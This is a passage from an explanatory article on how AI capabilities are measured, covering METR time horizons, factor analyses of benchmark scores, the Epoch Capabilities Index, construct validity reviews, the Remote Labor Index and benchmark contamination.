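METR estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model could do nearly everything in the suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. When METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

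Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in this update and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

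Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect individual horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in these estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon would become about 5 or 28 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

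### Is one demand enough?

The ADeLe Team argues that a single dimension has limited power to explain or predict results. Its rubrics include working time, which the team found very predictive, but it says adding other dimensions improves the predictions substantially.

METR's own data support part of this argument. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes that it had estimated for the model at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If only human time mattered, the model would have about a 50% chance on each attempt, and in six attempts it would always succeed or always fail on only about 3% of the tasks. So tasks of similar length must differ in other ways that affect the model's chance of success.

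The same proportional increase in human time can also add different amounts of difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

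The relationship also changes with the type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a 12-hour horizon in software would not apply to office work in general.

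Human time still has advantages over ADeLe's ratings. People understand hours better than a level of 4.3 in natural science, the time scale has no upper limit, and METR can time people on a task instead of asking a language model to rate it. The ADeLe Team's evidence comes largely from exam-style questions, so it does not show how much the extra ratings would improve predictions for day-long programming tasks, where planning and recovering from mistakes may matter more than anything in the 18 rubrics.

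One number may be enough to track progress in software, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to trust a model with a particular job. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations for one of the new tasks in METR's November update, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another new task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend heavily on judgement, and the time a person needs for them does not measure how much judgement they require.

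## Do scores on many tests reflect one ability or several?

The ADeLe researchers chose their 18 dimensions before looking at any results. Other researchers start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and look for the smallest number of abilities that could explain the scores.

In these tables, a language model that scores higher than others on one test usually scores higher on other tests too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so the subject of a test made little difference.

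### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks are correlated. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, many abilities must each be improved separately, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

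The correlations also depend on the range of models tested. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose that ten models from 2023 average 20% on a mathematics test and a coding test, and ten models from 2026 average 80% on both. If the scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points within each year, and mathematics and coding scores are uncorrelated within each year, the correlation across all 20 models is still 0.97.

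### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items from the same table of right and wrong answers. In its common two-parameter form,

P(correct) = logistic(a × (ability − difficulty))

This is the S-shaped curve from the Animal-AI and METR calculations. The number *a* is the item's *discrimination*, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. In this invented example, both items have a difficulty of 1.5:

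| Item | Model with ability 1 | Model with ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination 1 | 38% | 62% |
| Discrimination 4 | 12% | 88% |

A right answer to the second item is much stronger evidence that the model is the more able one. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses these properties to choose which items to give a model.

The Animal-AI study based task difficulty on measured distances and sizes. IRT instead estimates the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable. An item is difficult if mostly strong models solve it, and a model is strong if it solves difficult items. The ADeLe Team objects to this circularity. The estimates can still predict results well, but a high difficulty shows only that these models tended to fail the item, not what the item requires.

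This form of IRT also assumes a single ability, so it cannot detect whether that ability mixes several different things, as *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out. Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities and each item a weight for each of them. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) combined this method with a careful choice of items. After giving a model only 16 items, it predicted results on 112 held-out tasks to within 7%.

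### One factor, two or three?

Factor analysis treats a model's overall score on each test as a weighted sum of a few hidden *factors* plus an error specific to that test. The weights are called *loadings*. If a test has a loading of 0.8 on one factor, a model one standard deviation above average on that factor should score 0.8 standard deviations above average on the test.

In 2023, Ilić concluded that language models have a single general factor, similar to the general intelligence that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed for people in 1904. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a larger study that Ilić published with Gignac in 2024. Ilić and Gignac assigned each test to an ability from a theory of human intelligence, such as reasoning or quantitative knowledge, but this arrangement did not fit the scores of their 591 language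 models. A statistical model with one general factor and one narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge did fit. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the scores.

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 34 tasks from Stanford's HELM project. They named the factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The fit was below the usual standard in social science, which they attributed to the small number of models. The factors were also correlated, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, for example. A general ability could produce such correlations, so the one-factor and three-factor findings conflict less than they seem to.

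Epoch AI used principal component analysis, a related method without separate error terms. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was only borderline significant. It had positive weights on tasks in which a model operates a computer, and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Epoch AI sees it as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

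Most of these analyses are exploratory, meaning a program finds the factors and the researchers name them afterwards. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* objects that the data can never reject factors found this way. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers state in advance which factor affects which test, as Ilić and Gignac did with the human abilities, so the data can prove them wrong.

### How the choice of models and tests changes the answer

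An ability can appear as a factor only if the models differ in it. If every model writes fluent English, fluency explains none of the differences between their scores, however much the tests depend on it. The same is true of an ability that no model has. The ADeLe Team blames the conflicting results mainly on this problem, because each study used a different generation of models, and on sets of tests that were too narrow.

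Details of the studies support this explanation. Burnell and colleagues used models released between June 2021 and January 2023, and their tasks included plain text prediction, which produced the language-modelling factor. Epoch AI used only benchmarks created since 2023, mostly on mathematics, coding and computer use, so its analysis was unlikely to find such a factor.

Adding very different tests to an analysis can make finer distinctions within one area look unimportant. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found three factors: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) analysed ten safety benchmarks together with six reasoning benchmarks and found a single safety dimension.

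### What BenchMIRT found inside the benchmarks

Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, published in September 2026, applies multidimensional IRT to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 individual questions from those 16 benchmarks. Ai2 gave the program no information about what each benchmark was meant to test. The program found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning, and both reappeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

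Most benchmarks matched their stated purpose, but scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually group with safety tests, followed general reasoning much more closely. One BBQ question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A model can get it wrong by relying on a stereotype about age or by losing track of who did what.

WMDP tests dangerous knowledge, such as how to misuse a biological agent, and gives a model a better score when it refuses or fails to supply that knowledge. Models with stronger general reasoning tended to score lower, so a weak model can get a good safety score because it lacks the knowledge.

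Some benchmarks mix different kinds of question, and an average score can hide the differences between them. In WildJailbreak, scores on the harmful prompts were linked more closely to safety, while scores on the harmless prompts, which test whether a model refuses too often, were linked more closely to general reasoning.

### Is the general factor just model size?

Larger language models do better on most tests, so a general factor might reflect little more than size. In Burnell's study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In Ilić and Gignac's study, size explained 25% of the variance in the general factor.

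Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the hardest BIG-bench tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve for each task to predict scores from the number of parameters, and correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across tasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the pattern, but models of the same size still tend to do well or badly on many tasks at once. They may differ in how much text they trained on, which the curves do not account for.

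An ordinary factor analysis of these scores gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. Kearns proposed a "structured capabilities model" that lets size influence the abilities and converts the scores so that they follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. With both changes, the dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the original factor was largely a proxy for size. However, converting the scores without including size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split came from the shape of the curve. Size still explained between 38% and 55% of the variance in each of the three new factors.

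Kearns also hid one task at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it from their other results. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new model, 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for predictions from the number of parameters alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. The much larger third error shows that results on other tasks contain information that the number of parameters does not.

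BenchMIRT's reasoning dimension could also partly reflect model size. Finding the same dimension in repeated analyses shows that the method is stable, but not why some models are stronger on that dimension.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Even if models have several abilities, a single scale is useful for comparing models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their method uses models tested on two benchmarks to link them, so that models tested on only one of the two can be compared.

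The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of this work and now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It applies the IRT formula to a whole benchmark's score, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 but differ in slope, the equivalent of discrimination:

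| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, and say they chose it for simplicity. Their estimates fit the scores fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. They also explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Some agreement is expected, however, because both the estimates and the time horizons rise over time.

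The errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for some fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had a general score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. The general index would therefore have misled someone choosing a model for programming.

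The ADeLe Team objects that the scale is unstable because it depends on the models and benchmarks in the data, which change every few months. For example, Ho and colleagues explain that few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so the method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. These estimates should change when stronger models arrive, which can change other scores too.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's value "may shift slightly" even if its own results have not changed, because the calculation uses all the data together. To keep values comparable, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one of the index's creators says the rough plan is to keep these two values as benchmarks are added, and to let users choose their own set of benchmarks. Fixing two models stops the whole scale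 from shifting or stretching, but other models can still move relative to them. For instance, if Epoch AI added many coding benchmarks, Claude models would probably rise relative to Gemini models.

Technical choices also affect the index. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a new statistical method, which Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The method cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI first lowers such scores to 99.9%. On the logistic curve, 99.9% corresponds to a margin of 6.9, and 99% to 4.6. Within days, Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cap affects the index.

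Epoch AI says a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection is fair because a different S-shaped curve could fit the same scores and space the models differently. The order of models far apart on the scale is much more reliable than any claim about how many times faster progress has become.

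A high ECI also doesn't mean that a model is good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### Ranking agents across many games

RL researchers usually summarise rescaled Atari scores with a mean, median or interquartile mean, and seldom look for the abilities behind them. One reason is that the algorithm trains a separate policy for each game, so a correlation between games would describe how well the algorithm learns.

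An agent can have a higher average score than another and still be worse at most games. Suppose agent A has human-normalised scores of 9.0, 0.5 and 0.4 in three games, and agent B has 1.2, 1.1 and 0.8. A's mean is 3.3 and B's is about 1.0, but B scores higher in two of the three games.

Lanctot and colleagues discuss methods that treat each game as a voter who ranks the agents. A Condorcet winner is an agent that beats each of the others in a majority of games. Soft Condorcet Optimization, the method that did better than Elo on their Atari data, is designed to rank such an agent first if there is one. Voting prevents one extreme result from dominating the ranking, but it also ignores the size of a win, so A's enormous lead in the first game counts no more than B's small lead in the third.

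Another method, Nash averaging, calculates ratings from the equilibrium of a game in which the players choose agents. Adding a copy of an agent does not affect the result. This would be useful for rating language models, since public leaderboards contain many near copies. Ilić and Gignac cut their list from 3,862 models to 591 partly to remove redundant ones.

Lanctot and colleagues also studied how to rank agents with fewer tests. In each round, their program chooses a game and two agents, receives a score for each agent and updates its ranking. They measure the error mainly by counting the pairs of agents in the wrong order. They average this error over all rounds, so methods that find a good ranking early do better. When the agents that did best varied widely from game to game, the error fell faster if the program chose games by proportional representation, a voting principle that gives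 each group of similar voters influence in proportion to its size.

Adaptive tests of language models have a similar aim, but choose questions whose difficulty and discrimination are already known from other models' answers. UK AISI found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough for several safety benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. The saving depends on the same questions being hard for the new model as for the earlier ones. Ten questions may not reveal an unusual mix of strengths.

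## Does a benchmark measure the ability it claims to measure?

A benchmark may not test the ability its name suggests. For example, researchers usually classify BBQ as a safety benchmark, but the BenchMIRT analysis found that its scores track general reasoning much more closely than safety. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides the claim that a benchmark measures a particular ability into parts that a reader can check.

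Benchmark designers start with a *phenomenon*, an abstract quality such as reasoning, then choose a *task* for the model and a *metric* for scoring it. In GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer, and the metric is exact match. GSM8K has construct validity to the extent that correct answers are good evidence of that kind of reasoning.

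Psychologists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, such as personality, and they distinguish several kinds of validity. The table restates these as questions about a score.

| Question | Kind of validity | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test cover the ability? | Content | Items from every important part of it |
| Does the score depend on anything else? | Discriminant | Low correlation with tests of other abilities |
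| Does it agree with other tests of the same ability? | Convergent | High correlation with those tests |
| Does it predict performance in use? | Predictive and ecological | Later success on real tasks, and a test that resembles them |

A benchmark can omit part of the ability it claims to measure without anyone noticing. Some designers reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a test built only from them provides little evidence of how well language models calculate with large numbers, which is harder for them.

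Zhou and colleagues give an example of a score that depends on knowledge as well as reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, a set of competition problems, and 59.1% on GPQA, the difficult science test. GPQA requires less reasoning but also requires knowledge of natural and applied science, so reading both figures as reasoning scores would lead to the wrong conclusion that its reasoning is harder. The model's scores also varied widely across tests that supposedly measure mathematical reasoning, from 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard to 90.5% on GSM8K.

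Agreement with other tests is weak evidence that a benchmark measures the ability it claims to measure. Epoch AI found that scores on benchmarks in different categories correlate almost as strongly as scores on benchmarks in the same category. If a new reasoning test correlates with older reasoning tests, it would therefore probably correlate almost as well with tests of something else.

A realistic benchmark can also be a poor predictor of real-world performance. Under the first settings that Kadian and colleagues tried, success in a close simulated copy of a room hardly predicted the robot's success in the real one.

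### A review of 445 benchmark papers

Bean and colleagues checked how often the designers of language-model benchmarks address these questions. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini narrowed them further to 522. Twenty-nine experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

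| What the reviewers found | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Items chosen only for convenience | 12.3% |
| Items chosen partly for convenience | a further 27.0% |
| A comparison with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |

Of the papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Only about 41% of the papers (0.782 × 0.522) therefore gave a widely accepted definition.

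Convenience sampling means taking whatever questions are easily available, such as those in an existing exam, in which case the sample reflects the exam's purpose and gaps. Random sampling, which 17.1% of the papers used at least in part, requires designers to describe the whole range of possible items before drawing from it.

The missing statistics are a different problem, because a test can measure the right ability and still be too small to separate two models. According to a summary of the review in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, apparent wins could then be due to chance.

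These shares are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. It records what authors wrote, so a benchmark whose authors never discussed its validity may still be a good one.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

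1. Define the phenomenon, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. If a task needs a strict answer format or background knowledge, test those on their own and adjust for them.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of possible tasks, and include reworded versions, since small changes of wording can affect a model's answers.
4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare scores on the old and new versions.
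5. Prepare for contamination by keeping some items private and checking whether the source material is already in common training data.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty of every main score.
7. Analyse the errors. If models fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon, the test needs changing.
8. Justify each step from the definition to the final claim.

Bean and colleagues applied the list to GSM8K. Its creators wrote the questions from scratch, had people check them and reported results over several runs. They also recognised that arithmetic slips could hide good reasoning, and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would instead let every model answer with a mathematical expression for the scoring program to work out, so that all models are treated alike. GSM8K has no private items, and its creators published no analysis of errors. Bean and colleagues conclude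 that it is generally valid for school mathematics, and that people need to take more care when citing it as a test of logical reasoning.

### Auditing benchmarks by their demands

The review relied on what designers wrote about their tests. Zhou and colleagues also examined the items, using the ADeLe ratings of how much of each ability an item demands. For every benchmark in their collection, they compared these demands with the abilities its designers said it measured.

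They counted a benchmark as measuring an ability if its items' demand for that ability, on a scale from 0 to 5 and above, had an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. They required this spread because a test with a wide range of levels shows where a model begins to fail. The average demand for every other ability should stay below 2.

Fourteen of the 20 benchmarks measured at least one ability by this rule. The ADeLe Team later published an overlap figure for each of the 14, and nine of those figures were zero. The table shows four of the benchmarks, with the designers' claims translated into ADeLe's terms.

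| Benchmark | Claimed | Measured | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | Natural, applied, formal and social sciences; critical thinking | Natural and applied sciences | 40% |
| Omni-Math | Abstraction; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; formal sciences | Abstraction; logical reasoning; attention; identifying relevant information | 33% |
| MedCalcBench | Natural and formal sciences; quantitative reasoning | Attention | 0% |
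| TimeQA | Quantitative and logical reasoning | Everyday knowledge | 0% |

The team gives no formula, but all five non-zero figures match the number of abilities both claimed and measured divided by the number either claimed or measured. For Omni-Math, the lists of claimed and measured abilities contain six different abilities and share two, which gives 2/6, or 33%. The others include 25% for ChemLLMBench and 17% each for MMLU-Pro and a set called Math.

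A benchmark can fail the rule and still measure an ability, because a test whose items are all equally difficult fails automatically. If every item demanded level 4 logical reasoning, the standard deviation of the demand levels would be 0 and the test would count as not measuring logical reasoning, although it would show quite well whether a model can reason at that level. TruthQuest, a set of puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, is one of the six benchmarks that met the rule for no ability. GPT-4o got only 43% of it right, so the puzzles evidently demand some ability. Either that demand hardly varies between puzzles or none of the rubrics covers it.

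Small changes to the cut-offs also matter. In Omni-Math, the standard deviation for logical reasoning rounds to 1.0. Raising the cut-off from 1.0 to 1.05 would remove logical reasoning from the list of measured abilities and halve the overlap, to 17%.

The overlap between claimed and measured abilities also depends on how researchers translate the designers' claims. MedCalcBench asks models to calculate medical scores from patient records, and its designers said that it tests, among other things, the extraction of patients' details. Zhou and colleagues translated the designers' claims into quantitative reasoning and two fields of knowledge. They found that the test measures attention, so the overlap was zero. If they had also counted extraction as attention, it would have been 25%.

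So the figure of nine in 14 depends heavily on the researchers' choices. Another result depends less on those choices, namely that 12 of the 14 benchmarks made substantial demands that their designers had not listed. For example, TimeQA and two similar tests of reasoning about time varied mainly in how much everyday knowledge they required. Whatever cut-off they prefer, designers can respond by adding items that need more reasoning and less knowledge.

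### Does success in many games show general ability?

The same questions apply to games. Does the score depend on anything besides skill? It did in the original Atari environment, where the Brute scored well by replaying memorised moves. Do similar tests agree? Not always, since Rainbow was a leading agent on Atari but much less consistent than PPO on Procgen. Coverage is the hardest of the questions for games, because researchers have often used them to support claims about ability in general. The argument can be set out like this:

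1. The agent plays every game in the set well.
2. The games are varied enough to represent tasks in general.
3. A single system plays all of them.
4. Its success comes from an ability that is not specific to these games.
5. That ability will work on tasks outside the set.

If all five hold, the agent has general ability. DeepMind's Agent57 is a good test case. Badia, Piot and colleagues introduced it in *Agent57* (2020) as the first RL agent to score above the usual human baseline on all 57 Atari games. Earlier agents had high average scores but played several of the hardest games very badly. Agent57 learns a family of policies, some that mostly explore and some that mostly collect points, and a separate mechanism chooses which to favour as training goes on.

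The first premise, that Agent57 plays the games well, largely holds. Agent57 scored above the human reference in every game, so there are no failures hidden by an average. But the reference is a tester with about two hours of practice per game, so "well" means better than a fairly new player.

The second premise is much weaker. All 57 Atari games run on one console, with the same joystick and a running score. They differ in what the player must do, but none requires a conversation or a decision whose consequences appear weeks later. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) compare this kind of claim to a children's story about a museum that is supposed to display everything in the world, where the last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside. They argue that any set of tasks is finite and comes from a particular context, so no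 collection can stand for tasks in general merely by being large. Doubling the number of Atari games would therefore give better evidence only about Atari games.

The third premise fails for the trained policies, because Agent57 is trained from scratch on each game and ends up with 57 separate sets of parameters. The network that plays Pong was never trained on Skiing. The premise holds for the learning algorithm, which is the same for every game, so the argument can only be about the algorithm.

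Even then, the fourth premise is doubtful. Agent57's designers knew which games earlier agents had failed at and built a method to overcome those failures, so some of its success may come from fitting the method to this suite. It also needed nearly 80 billion frames of practice, or about 40 years of continuous play, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022). An agent that could learn almost anything in 40 years would be general in one sense, but people would not usually call it a quick learner.

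Agent57's result is not evidence for the fifth premise, because the agent was tested on the same games it was trained on. It does show that one algorithm, with the same settings for every game, can learn to beat a moderately practised person at a wide range of Atari games if it has almost unlimited practice. That was a real advance on earlier algorithms that failed completely at some of these games.

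The third premise does hold for a finished language model, since the same parameters answer every question. But the fourth is harder to check than it is for Agent57, because the training text may contain the questions or very similar ones.

### Testing models on paid work

A benchmark can address doubts about coverage by taking its tasks from work that people want done. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues released in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in areas such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer about 11.5 hours.

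An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work, such as a set of drawings or a working game. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The score is the share of projects that pass, and a nearly finished project gets no credit.

When the index came out, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, the best score was 41.3%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. In the same results, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each passed about 21%.

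The index does unusually well on some of the four questions. Its tasks were real work, whereas fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Evaluators who use it also don't have to base claims about jobs on exam scores. But a project may fail for many reasons, from a misread brief to a corrupted file, so the score is weak evidence of which ability was missing. The score measures output, and an evaluator who wants a capability profile would also need something like ADeLe's ratings.

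Coverage is still incomplete because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking with the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. The index also excludes physical work by definition. Freelance projects tend to come with a written brief and a clear end, while an employee often has to work out what needs doing and may have to deal with the results for years.

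The comparison with humans is also limited because each reference is one freelancer's finished work, and the index does not measure how often a second freelancer would match it. If professionals matched one another's work only 80% of the time, 41.3% would be about half the human rate rather than two fifths.

For these reasons, a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that the model could take over 41.3% of remote jobs, or even that a client could safely hand over 41.3% of projects. Someone has to find out which results are good enough, and checking a building plan or a data analysis can take hours. The index also doesn't count projects that a model mostly completes and a person finishes, which may be the more common arrangement. Success may not carry over to other workplaces either, since Fable 5.2 fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's tests at Epoch AI.

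### Why flawed benchmarks have still worked

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as the "iron rule" of machine learning, because researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the previous best score. The phrase comes from Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. If so many benchmarks have doubtful validity, why did a field that relied on them make so much progress?

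Hardt (2026) argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not the score of any one model. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay announcing the book lays out the argument. Hardt accepts the usual criticisms, including that researchers exploit quirks in the data and that results often fail to carry over to the real world. Under the textbook rules of statistics, a test set should stay locked away, but researchers put theirs on the internet and competed on them for years. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase Quanta Magazine repeated in an October 2026 interview with him.

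His best evidence comes from image recognition. More than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on the much bigger ImageNet, and the ImageNet order carries over well to many other datasets. This is surprising because one would expect so much reuse to produce methods that suit only CIFAR-10.

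Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it, with noisy data collected from the web. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets.

Suppose design A scores 80% on one image test and design B scores 70%, and they score 52% and 45% on a second test. A researcher couldn't tell from either test how well A would recognise images in general, but would choose A using either one. A field can improve for years by choosing designs this way, even if it has no valid measure of "visual understanding".

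The defence supports comparisons but not absolute claims, such as that 41.3% of freelance projects pass or that an agent plays at human level. Those are claims about scores. Rankings don't hold everywhere either. Gervet and colleagues found that the end-to-end navigation policy that did worst in simulation did best in a real home. Hardt's image results come from designs that researchers trained from scratch on the same data. RL researchers usually do something similar, but RL algorithms seem to differ more in which environments suit them.

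Iranmanesh (2026) argues, without claiming that benchmarking was a mistake, that any dominant criterion favours what it can measure, and that people easily overlook what it omits because the system appears to be working. Stable rankings cannot answer this objection. They show that researchers picked the better of the methods they compared, but give no evidence about the methods they dropped because no benchmark rewarded them.

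Hardt himself thinks that language models have weakened the old defence. ImageNet-era researchers trained every design on the same images, whereas each language model is trained on a different and mostly unknown part of the internet. A weaker model can score higher because its training data happened to include more material relevant to the test. His remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. This brings language-model testing closer to RL practice, but it measures how well a model does after fine-tuning for the task, whereas chatbot users get a model without that fine-tuning.

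Combining many tasks into one ranking also makes the ranking sensitive to irrelevant changes, which Hardt explains by treating each task as a voter. The more the tasks differ, the more sensitive the ranking becomes. For example, adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark can reverse the order of the top models.

Finally, he worries about who will mark the answers once models exceed the knowledge of the people checking them. Language models can act as judges, but they are biased towards their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a small set of answers that people have marked reliably. However, when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction improves precision no more than doubling that set would, so an evaluator with 500 reliably marked answers would get at most the precision of 1,000.

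## Can a system score well without having the ability?

A high score is evidence of an ability only if the system needed that ability to get it. A language model may score well on mazes written out as text because the mazes and their solutions were in its training data. Or it may have practised on thousands of mazes from the same generator and learned habits that work only on those. The checking program may also wrongly accept routes that pass through walls. Any of these can produce the same score as real skill at finding routes.

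### Having seen the answers

Contamination can raise a score without accounting for all of it. For example, a model that could solve 60% of a test's items unaided and had memorised the answers to a random quarter of all the items would score 25% + 0.75 × 60% = 70%. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour.

One way to check is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model. The researchers matched these to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers.

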